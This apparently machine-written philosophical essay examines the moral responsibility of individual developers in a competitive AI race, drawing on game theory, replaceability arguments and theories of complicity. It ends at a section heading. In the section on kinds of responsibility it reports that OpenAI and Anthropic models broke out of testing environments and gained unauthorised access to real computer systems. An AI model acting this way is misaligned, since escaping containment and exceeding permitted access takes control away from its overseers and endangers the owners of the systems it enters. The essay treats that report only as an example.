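# Moral responsibility of individual developers in a competitive AI race

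## What is the AI race, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

The AI race is the competition among companies to build the most capable general AI models. Each company gains by being ahead, and caution slows it down. Many participants also say that the technology could end in catastrophe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading companies, publicly repeated a question that such people often hear: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post at length, along with a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and agreed that AI could kill all humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls asking himself a similar question in the years before he founded the company,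 which was whether he should work in the field at all.

A syndicated essay that NDTV carried that month gives the three usual answers. Some builders think the chance to end disease and poverty with AI is worth the risk. Others think nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, much as nobody can fully test a spacecraft on the ground. The third answer, the argument from the race, is that if one company slows down, a less careful one will get there first. Only this argument depends on what other people would do, which makes it awkward to assess, since every participant could make it at once and each could be right.

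### Who takes part

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an August 2026 survey by the Chinese business site TMTPost, treats four American companies as the giants of the field: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta also belongs on the list. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts twelve models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released in the six weeks to 18 November. China has contenders too, including Alibaba. Its Qwen4-Max came out in the same ten days of November as new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

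There are at least two AI races, one inside the other. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing hard with each other while both try to outpace Chinese companies, a contest the Trump administration also wants to win. A pact between the two American firms could settle their rivalry but leave the contest with China unchanged.

"The labs" is shorthand for several groups of people who make different choices. Leaders such as Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk decide what to train and when to release it. Researchers and engineers build the models. Some do capabilities work, which makes models more able, and others do safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous, though one project can be both. Coxon did capabilities work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Hubinger's safety team looks for ways in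 which Anthropic's own safety methods could fail.

The race also has funders, including venture investors, philanthropic donors and now ordinary shareholders. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in a single round. Parekh (2026), in the analyst's newsletter *AI*, valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion in late November, by which time it was publicly listed, and OpenAI, which was still private, at $1.25 trillion.

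### Two labs and two games

Companies that fear the outcome of an AI race may still not slow down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If one company cuts its safety spending and speeds up, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut too. They end up in roughly the order they started in, with more dangerous systems. This requires a real advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues assume but do not claim to have shown. In many industries, firms that enter late do better.

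Game theory makes the structure easier to see. Suppose two labs can each show restraint or race. The numbers below are invented, and Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **Lab A races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everything turns on T, the payoff to a lab that races while the other holds back.

Let T be 4. If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because if Lab A thinks Lab B will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from racing, which is exactly 1 more whatever *p* is.

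Now let T be 2. If Lab B races, Lab A still does better to race. But if Lab B restrains, Lab A does better to restrain too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, in which both labs restrain or both race. Restraint still has an expected payoff of 3*p*, while racing has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half, so each lab has reason to restrain if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

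Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to list what makes cooperation more likely: more trust, a better payoff when everyone shows restraint, a smaller loss for a developer who shows restraint alone, a smaller gain for one who races alone, and a worse payoff when everyone races. Trust can be enough to produce cooperation in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

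It is unclear which of the two games the AI race is. Askell and colleagues left open whether AI companies face a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be. One reason to think the race is an assurance game is that labs deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later, which reduces the gain from cheating. But Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would make the race more like a game played once. Amodei now says that AI systems are starting to help build their successors, so this caveat may apply.

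Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the pace, and hundreds of AI employees had signed an open letter for a slowdown in July. These statements fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in either game wants its rival to hold back and so has equal reason to call for restraint. Steps that require a sacrifice or can be checked would be better evidence of which game the labs are in.

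The race may not fit either game. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace pointed out that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compares the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because he trusts his own footwork more than someone else's. In the table's terms, racing together might be worth −1, less than the 0 for being left behind. If T is 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a lab that races is making a mistake by its own standards. If T is 4, each lab wants to race only if the other yields, which is the game of chicken.

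A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finds a similar variety of cases, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. In the preprint's model, whether the two sides pause or race depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

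The difference between the games matters morally because it changes what a racing lab has to answer for. In an assurance game, "we race because they will" is a claim about whether rivals can be trusted, so it is fair to ask the lab how it knows, what it did to find out, and whether it gave its rivals reason to trust it in return. Coxon described this kind of reasoning at Anthropic, writing that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must do it themselves. If that belief is wrong or carelessly formed, much of the defence for racing fails.

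If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back. A lab that held back alone would be worse off and might lose the lead. This makes it harder to blame a lab for failing to stop by itself, but there is a stronger case for blaming it if it failed to work for rules and penalties that would change these incentives.

It doesn't follow from either game that racing is right. The payoffs are the labs' own and leave out the people an accident would kill. Askell and colleagues note that a price war has the same structure as a race on safety, and customers welcome it. The race on safety is objectionable because the harm falls on outsiders. The payoffs also depend partly on what the people inside the labs care about, so leaders who gave full weight to strangers' lives might find that their own T was 2 and not 4. Askell and colleagues warn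 that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about the race often switch between them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An incident of this kind can illustrate each meaning, though the details about individuals are invented.

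A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it. An engineer who set up the test environment bears some causal responsibility even if she did everything well.

Whether someone is to blame for a past action depends on what she knew, what she should have known and what choice she had. If an engineer noticed that a test had an open route to the internet and ran it anyway to keep to a schedule, she is to blame for what followed.

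Duty concerns what someone ought to do now. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. An employee who joined the week after the break-out would have had no part in causing it and would deserve no blame, but could still have a duty to help prevent another.

Legal liability is what a court can make someone pay or do. The owner of a computer that the models broke into, for example, might sue the company for damages. Liability and moral blame don't always fall on the same firms. Liability for AI also tends to fail when the potential harm is greatest. Askell and colleagues observe that a harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and that courts can hold a company liable only if a working legal system survives the accident. A firm that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to treat an unlimited disaster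 as worse than a very large one.

### Excuse and justification

Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer an excuse or a justification. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies some or all of the blame. For example, an engineer who releases a dangerous model after her manager falsifies the test results acts wrongly, but she has an excuse if she had no reason to doubt the results. Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong. A safety team claims a justification when it deliberately trains a small model to deceive, in a sealed setting, in order to learn how to detect deception. The training would be objectionable without that purpose.

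Coxon's own answers to his question include a possible excuse and an attempted justification. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake, which, if true, could be an excuse. He reported that people at Anthropic build because they trust nobody else to do it responsibly, which is an attempted justification. Amodei (2026) attempts another in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues that not building would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Coxon is a former employee describing two companies and Amodei is a chief executive describing his own, and either could be mistaken about motives.

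The distinction between justification and excuse has practical consequences. If a lab's work is justified, other people may join, fund or otherwise help it. If the work is wrong and its staff are merely excused, outsiders have reason to stop it, and the staff lose their excuse once they learn that it is wrong. "The race would go on without us" can be offered as either. As a justification, it means that the work does no additional harm. As an excuse, it means that the pressure was too great to expect anyone to resist, which is a much weaker claim and gives no one a reason to take the job.

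### Blame for a risk that never comes about

The catastrophe that critics of the AI race fear may never happen, but in ordinary life we blame people for creating serious risks even when no accident follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong, because he exposed other people to serious danger without a good enough reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the exposure is itself a harm to those people or some other kind of wrong. On either view, the judgement depends on what he knew and chose when he started driving.

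The same reasoning applies to a lab. If its work raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected toll would be 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, even though by far the most likely outcome would be no deaths. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would accept a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which is roughly the figure some lab staff give for AI.

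The comparison is fair up to a point. The AI case is worse in that passengers choose to board a plane, while nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species. But engineers can estimate a plane's failure rate from long experience, while a researcher's one-in-ten estimate may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios also says. And a risk can be acceptable when the benefit is large enough and goes to the people who bear the risk, as when a dying patient takes an experimental drug. Much therefore depends on whether people outside the labs had any say.

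Amodei objects to comparing AI development to a gamble. He argues that the odds aren't fixed, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. He is surely right that care matters, but this makes builders more responsible for the risk, since they partly control the odds.

People seem to deserve more or less blame because of things outside their control, a problem that the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in 1976. Two labs might release models with the same known flaw after the same hurried tests. If criminals exploit only one of the models, most observers will condemn its lab more harshly, although both labs behaved the same way.

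One response is that the two labs are equally reckless, and the unlucky one only owes more in repair and compensation. Another is that results change what a person has done, since one lab now has victims and the other has none. The dispute is hard to settle for ordinary accidents, but the first response looks better for extinction, because if people wait for the result before judging the labs, no one might be left to judge them.

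Avoiding catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the risk had been low, because labs that took reckless risks would usually avoid it too. Suppose observers disagree about whether the race carried a 10% or a 1% chance of catastrophe. Humanity would avoid catastrophe 90% of the time under the first estimate and 99% of the time under the second, so avoiding it would lower the odds in favour of the higher estimate by only about 9%.

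Who faces the choice is also a matter of luck, which Nagel counted as a separate kind of luck. An engineer who entered the field in 1995 never had to decide whether to help train a frontier model, and might have made the same decision as today's engineers. This gives people outside the labs a reason to be modest when they blame those inside, but it doesn't weaken the obligations of an engineer who does face the choice.

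## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would do the same work?

A researcher who thinks frontier AI is dangerous may still help to build it, reasoning that the lab would otherwise hire someone else. This replaceability argument is much older than AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, using it in 2002 to defend the arms trade. He said that if Britain shut down its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms.

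With its steps written out, the argument has four premises:

1. If I turn this work down, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it as well and as soon as I would, and my refusal will change nothing else that matters.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. Nobody is to blame for an act that is not wrong.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, taking the job makes no difference to the outcome. Premise 3 then implies that taking it is not wrong, and premise 4 implies that the researcher is not to blame. In this form the argument is an attempted justification, though people often call it an excuse.

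The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of a terrible act it wouldn't cover, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. He still finds the argument hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. He is sympathetic to consequentialism, so he doesn't dispute premise 3 and argues that premise 2 is often false.

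### Small differences

A tiny difference is easy to confuse with no difference. Glover uses an example to show why tiny differences count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Before the next raid they develop scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

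Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate already winning by thousands changes nothing.

AI research looks more like the beans than the election, at least if the danger depends on how much time people have to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and its speed depends only on how much work they do. If one of them leaves for a year and the lab does not replace her, it falls a thousandth of a year behind, or about 8.8 hours. If it hires someone 90% as good, it falls only a tenth as far behind, about 53 minutes. Suppose also that a year less to prepare for very powerful AI adds one percentage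 point to the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. A year's delay then saves 80 million lives in expectation, 8.8 hours saves 80,000, and 53 minutes saves 8,000.

The researcher whose replacement would be 90% as good is right that someone else would do her job, but on these numbers, 8,000 more people die if she stays. Even if the replacement were 99.99% as good, eight more people would die. And if all 1,000 researchers counted their own shares as zero, nobody would take responsibility for the 80 million deaths.

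She might object that 53 minutes changes the probability of catastrophe by only one in a million, which is too little to think about. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but we would not want nuclear engineers to ignore the same chance of killing a million. If reactors have many parts and each part runs that risk every day, a disaster will come fairly soon. The AI figure, though, is a guess divided by ten thousand, so it can be no more reliable than that guess.

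### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation treats one researcher's effect as a fixed share of the whole. If a lab has plenty of staff but too few chips, though, losing one person will slow it by less than a thousandth. Labs also release models on particular dates, but this need not change the expected delay. Suppose a lab releases models only at the end of each quarter and nobody knows how tight the next deadline will be. Losing 8.8 hours of progress will usually have no effect, but there is about a 1-in-250 chance that it makes the lab miss the date and wait another three months, so the expected delay is still 8.8 hours.

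Another assumption is that delay is good. Suppose the finished system would prevent five million deaths from disease each year. Then 8.8 hours of delay loses about 5,000 lives, still far fewer than the 80,000 it saves. But if an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, the same delay saves 4,000 lives and loses 5,000, so the researcher does more good by staying. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth, and extra time helps only if people use it to prepare.

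The calculation also leaves out other labs. If a rival is level, slowing one lab by 8.8 hours gives the world no extra time, because the rival still gets there at the original time. If the lab is even a day ahead, the world gets the whole delay. The replacement may also come from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill, and so on until someone enters from outside the field. If the researcher who left joins a competitor, she may have slowed nobody. Rivals could also respond to the delay by easing off, or by speeding up because the lead now looks within reach.

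These doubts leave it uncertain how large the difference is and whether it is good or bad, but that doesn't mean it is zero. A researcher who can't tell whether her work leads to tens of thousands more deaths or a thousand fewer has a reason to find out more, and she can't settle the question by pointing out that someone else would do the work.

### How hard is it to replace a frontier researcher?

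Replaceability was an early idea of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, which later put less weight on it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, still thinks that people should compare what happens if they take a job with what happens if they don't. But he admits that the charity had sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job was close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful careers. He apologises for this and for being slow to correct it.

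Todd gives several reasons why the direct effect is often large. An employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, in which case the job stays empty and premise 1 is false. If it does find someone, that person was its second choice and will probably do the job less well, which contradicts premise 2. Taking the job also keeps the second choice from whatever else they would have done with the year, which has further effects that are hard to trace. And even if replaceability halves the harm of taking a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still great. Todd advises people to investigate the particular job, for example by asking the employer what it would do without them.

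Frontier AI researchers also appear to be scarce. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls an accomplished technologist telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He adds that the number has grown, but very few people can advance the frontier, and standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year. He attributes this to supply and demand, since the work often requires a doctorate, which takes years to complete.

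High pay is indirect evidence that a person is hard to replace. A lab that pays $5 million for one researcher presumably expects the next candidate to be much less useful, or wants to keep this one away from a rival. But the pay of a few stars is weak evidence of how hard other researchers and engineers are to replace. The figure of 100 people is one person's rough estimate, reported secondhand, and was already dated in early 2025. Brookings also published the opposing argument that when people resign from AI labs over the company's direction, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

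By 2026, AI systems were another possible replacement for developers, since according to Amodei they were starting to help build their successors. If models take over more of the research, each ordinary engineer will be easier to replace. But the few people who direct the models may become harder to replace, because each will be responsible for more of the work.

If this is roughly right, the replaceability argument is most plausible for people whose work matters least. A star researcher can't easily use it, and neither can a company that outbid its rivals to hire her.

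Developers are also harder to replace when they act together. A lab can find a good substitute for one researcher, but not for 500 in the same month. Brookings notes that when the board of one AI company dismissed its chief executive, the staff got him back by threatening to leave en masse. Parfit concludes from cases like this that someone who has done the best he can alone should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and whether he could persuade it to do so.

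### What else a refusal changes

Premise 2 is that refusing the work changes nothing else that matters, and Glover thinks the weapons scientist's defence often fails here. If the scientist refuses, he can look for useful research, which the person who takes the job in his place would probably not have done. If his colleagues respect him, refusing on principle may make the work a little less respectable. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. He could take the job and deliberately work slowly, but he would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine so much dishonesty to one part of his life.

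Some of these effects reinforce themselves. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which reduces confidence further. Glover calls this a spiral. Resignations from a lab might work the same way, if each one makes the next a little easier. Usually no one can tell in advance where a spiral will start, so it is hard for a researcher to be sure that her own departure will not contribute to one.

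Side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence on his colleagues and almost no chance of finding other work, and concedes that the balance may favour his taking the job. Few frontier researchers are so badly placed, because their skills are in demand and people listen to them, as the coverage of Coxon's resignation showed.

A more familiar reply to the scientist is "What if everyone did the same?" Glover thinks this doesn't help, because the answer depends on how the scientist describes what he is doing. The result would be terrible if everyone worked on chemical weapons, but no worse than it is now if everyone took such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The more relevant facts the description includes, the closer the question gets to "What difference does one person make?"

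### When one person really makes no difference

Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true in some case. In an example from Parfit, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. X can say that the man would have died anyway because of Y, and Y can say the same about X. If this defence works for one of them, it works for both, which would mean that neither wronged the man even though they shot him dead. Two labs that each released a model capable of causing a catastrophe could use the same defence.

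In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls that conclusion absurd and rejects premise 3. He argues that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He limits the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without this limit, the set could include Fred Astaire, who had no part in the death, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

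This reply fits rival labs better than it fits job applicants. The labs are all building, just as X and Y both shot, but the runner-up for a research job hasn't built anything. If she would have taken the job had the first choice declined, the smallest group who could have prevented the harm includes them both. Yet it seems wrong to say that she helped to cause a disaster if she spent the year teaching. Most people would blame a hired killer but not the person who would have replaced him.

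A simpler objection to premise 3 is that it matters who does the harm, an idea that is also central to the debate about complicity. Butterflies and Wheels gives the example of three young men who come across an old man alone. One is determined to rob him and can't be talked out of it, so one of the others does it instead. It would be ridiculous to call the robber blameless because his friend would have done it. But the essay is wrong to claim that consequentialists have to agree that he is to blame. A consequentialist normally compares what happens if this man commits the robbery with what happens if he doesn't, and the victim loses his money in both cases.

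Fairness can also count against someone who makes no difference. Suppose most AI researchers gave up well-paid jobs to bring about a slowdown, and one stayed on, certain that his work would not affect it. Glover might not object, since he sees little unfairness in leaving a task to others when this doesn't make it harder for them. But *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's paper, points out that people who care about fairness think it is bad in itself to leave one's part to others, even if nobody is worse off.

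In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit writes that he had been mistaken about sets of acts. He still thinks that X and Y together act wrongly, but he no longer thinks that each of them does, if "wrong" means producing a worse outcome than one could have. How much blame each man deserves depends instead on what he intended and had reason to believe. If X didn't know that Y was about to shoot, X was trying to kill someone, and Parfit thinks he deserves no less blame than a successful murderer. On this view, premise 3 is acceptable if "wrong" has that outcome-based meaning, but premise 4 is false.

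The case is harder to judge when each person knows about the other, as the labs do. If X and Y agreed in advance to both shoot, each acted wrongly by making it more likely that the other would shoot. If they made no agreement, Parfit considers their motives and the chance that others will hold back. If being the only one to hold back does no harm, and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too, each person ought to do so because it might help.

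On this view, a lab would be acting wrongly if it raced only because it was sure that its rivals would. But lab leaders usually claim that if they alone held back, they would make things worse by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter that also rejects Parfit's original view, proposes that in these cases people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. This seems more lenient toward AI researchers than toward gunmen, since hardly any researcher intends a catastrophe, but a researcher can be reckless without intending harm. If she thinks her work is dangerous and has never looked into whether the lab could replace her, she can't claim that she took the job because it would make no difference.

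### George and the keener chemist

In the best version of the argument, a careful person takes the job to keep out a careless one who would do it worse, and so makes the outcome better.

Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973 (slightly shortened in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*). George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family because their children are small. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a man with no scruples who will probably push the research faster.

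In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but is offered a job researching it. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because the research will go more slowly and his family will be better off. Williams objects that this reasoning makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, even when they fail to prevent someone else's deliberate act.

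Williams pairs George with Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepts that their deaths would be, in a sense, the outcome of Jim's refusal. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim that the refusal left him no alternative. A lab that blamed a researcher's resignation for its decision to hire someone reckless would be lying in the same way.

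Williams also thinks George's opposition to the work expresses his judgement that it is wrong, and is part of who he is. If George treats this opposition only as a discomfort to weigh against his salary and the other man's zeal, he loses his integrity.

Glover is not persuaded by this appeal to integrity, which he compares to Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He objects that a person who lives by this rule keeps his own conscience clear while other people suffer for it. Strong moral feelings can also be mistaken. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals and then decide, after considering the medical benefits, that his first reaction was too strong, without losing his integrity. Glover adds that we can admire a person for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake.

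Williams makes a better case for letting George refuse than for blaming a chemist who accepts. His argument is also weaker when more lives are at stake. If George's presence lowered the risk of human extinction, his relatives and neighbours could fairly ask why his integrity should come first. The argument also doesn't apply to researchers who like building frontier models and have no objection to the work.

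For AI, much depends on whether the careful researcher would make the work safer. She needs some control over it, because a careful engineer who writes training code to someone else's specification may produce the same code as a careless one. If the careless candidate joins a rival lab instead, he will be careless there. Conscientious applicants also allow a lab to hire more and better staff, so by applying they may help it move faster. Her claim that she would make the work safer would be more convincing if she could name a decision that she would make differently from her likely replacement and that her managers would accept.

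Each candidate for a job may also believe they are the careful one. Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that this belief is common in at least one lab, though it does not show the belief is false. Companies use the same argument about their competitors.

### Credit for good work

If being replaceable cancels a developer's blame for harm, it should also cancel credit for good done in the same job. Parfit accepts this when deciding what someone ought to do. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and I know that if I don't save the life, someone else certainly will. Parfit says I should save the arm and, when deciding, count saving the life as no benefit to that person.

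AI researchers are often tempted to discount the harm they do because someone else would do it anyway, without discounting the good they do for the same reason. A researcher might say that the lab would train its models without her, but that her safety work there makes them less dangerous. Suppose that in a year her capabilities work causes 80,000 deaths in expectation and her safety work prevents 100,000, and that a replacement would do 90% as much of each. If she counts everything she does, she saves a net 20,000 lives. If she counts only the difference she makes, she prevents 10,000 deaths and causes 8,000, so she saves a net 2,000 lives. If she discounts the harm but not the good, she will subtract 8,000 from 100,000 and think that she saves 92,000.

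Sometimes there is a good reason to treat capabilities work and safety work differently. If the replacement would do 90% as much capabilities work but only 10% as much safety work, then the researcher causes 8,000 more deaths than he would and prevents 90,000 more. This is the careful person's argument, and the symmetry objection does not refute it. But she needs evidence about how much of each kind of work the replacement would do, not just evidence that the lab would carry on without her.

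80,000 Hours had seen people make the mistake of ignoring a job's harm because someone else would do it, or of turning down a job at a good organisation for the same reason. Todd worried that 80,000 Hours had put people off valuable work, including work at the charity itself.

Most people give credit for a good act even when someone else would have done it. If a lifeguard pulls a child out of the sea while a second lifeguard stands ready, the parents will thank the first one, although the child would have lived anyway. It would be consistent to say that the lifeguard deserves no thanks and that a replaceable weapons scientist deserves no blame. But a researcher who accepts thanks for safety work that a colleague would otherwise have done can't escape blame for capabilities work by saying that a colleague would have done that too.

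## When does working for an AI lab make someone complicit?

A locksmith who knowingly cuts a key for a burglar is complicit in the burglary, even if another locksmith would have cut it. Being complicit means being responsible for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else carries out. An AI researcher might be complicit in the same way, even if her lab could easily replace her. Whether she is depends on what makes a person complicit, which philosophers disagree about.

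### Taking part and making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. More than a thousand aircraft took part. Many crews arrived when the firestorm was already burning, and hardly any airman could have changed the outcome by staying home. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the destruction, because each had what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in a group's joint act. An airman could have this intention without wanting civilians to die.

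John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought that complicity requires more than this. In his 2007 paper "Complicity and Causality", he argues that accomplices, like principals (the people who commit the wrong), have to make a difference to the world. An accomplice does this by affecting what the principal does.

Suppose the burglar loses the key on the way and kicks the door in. On a causal theory such as Gardner's, the locksmith did not contribute to the break-in, unless having the key encouraged the burglar to set out. On Kutz's theory, the locksmith is still accountable if he joined the plan, say for a share of the takings. Now suppose the locksmith sells keys to anyone who pays and doesn't care what they do with them. If the burglar uses the key, a causal theory counts the locksmith as complicit. It is harder to hold him accountable on Kutz's theory, because he hasn't joined anyone's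 plan.

Causal theories don't automatically excuse people who are replaceable, because someone can contribute to a harm even if another person would have done the same. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper about services for drug users, describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that anyone who supplies a key ingredient of a harm is complicit in it. On this view, someone who sells a murderer his gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere or used a kitchen knife.

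Large groups are a bigger problem for causal theories. Once Dresden was burning, one more load of bombs may have added almost nothing, yet it seems wrong for an airman to be less responsible because many others joined the raid. A possible solution is to consider people's failings together. *Being implicated* gives the example of Kim, who can't pay for a car repair because she has often failed to save. No single lapse explains her trouble, since she would have been short of money even if she had saved on that occasion, but the lapses together do. The careless choices of a thousand lab employees might explain a disaster in the same way.

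Kutz avoids this problem, but on his theory, who is complicit depends heavily on how we describe the joint project. The airmen took part in the raid, but they also took part in the war against Germany, as did millions of nurses and farmers.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert E. Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in their book, and think it is sometimes the best choice available. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while he protected Jews from the Holocaust, and few people think he should have refused to contribute. Lepora came to the subject through her work, as Hugo Slim recounts in his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. After she gave a medical talk in a poor country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when committing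 rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that people are complicit if they knowingly contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with them. A contribution counts even if it only might have an effect. But people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. In their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin call such people co-principals and hold each of them fully responsible. Someone whose involvement could not have affected the wrong, such as a person who pardons it after it is entirely over, is not complicit.

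*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an outline of the book, prints their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

CB is the accomplice's blame. BF is how bad the wrong is. RF is her responsibility for contributing, which depends on how voluntarily she acted and on whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. CF is the size of her contribution, which is larger if the wrong could not have happened without her, if she acted close to the end of the causal chain, if she could not undo what she did, or if she helped make the plan. SP is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

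A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but deserves no blame, because his responsibility factor (RF) is zero and both terms of the blame formula are multiplied by it. A person who shares none of the robbers' aims can still deserve blame, because shared purpose (SP) appears in only one of those terms.

The badness factor (BF) measures how bad the act was, not how much blame the person who did it deserves. Lepora and Goodin imagine a man who forces another man to kill a woman by threatening to kill the second man's wife. The killer does the worse thing, but the man who threatened him is more to blame because the killer acted under duress. By the same logic, an engineer could deserve more blame than her chief executive if she knew a model was unsafe and he sincerely thought it was safe.

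The formula gives only *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations can outweigh. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* with a fertility clinic that pushes costly treatments of unproven value. A doctor there did not set the policy, but she knows about it, and the clinic can't provide most of the treatments without doctors. She is therefore complicit and has to respond. She could challenge the policy, reduce her part in it, or openly state and justify her role while raising her concerns. Whether she is to blame overall depends on her response. A colleague who never offers the treatments and says nothing is not complicit on this account, but he is acquiescing, and Stanbury and colleagues think he has a responsibility to act too.

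### Four jobs at the same lab

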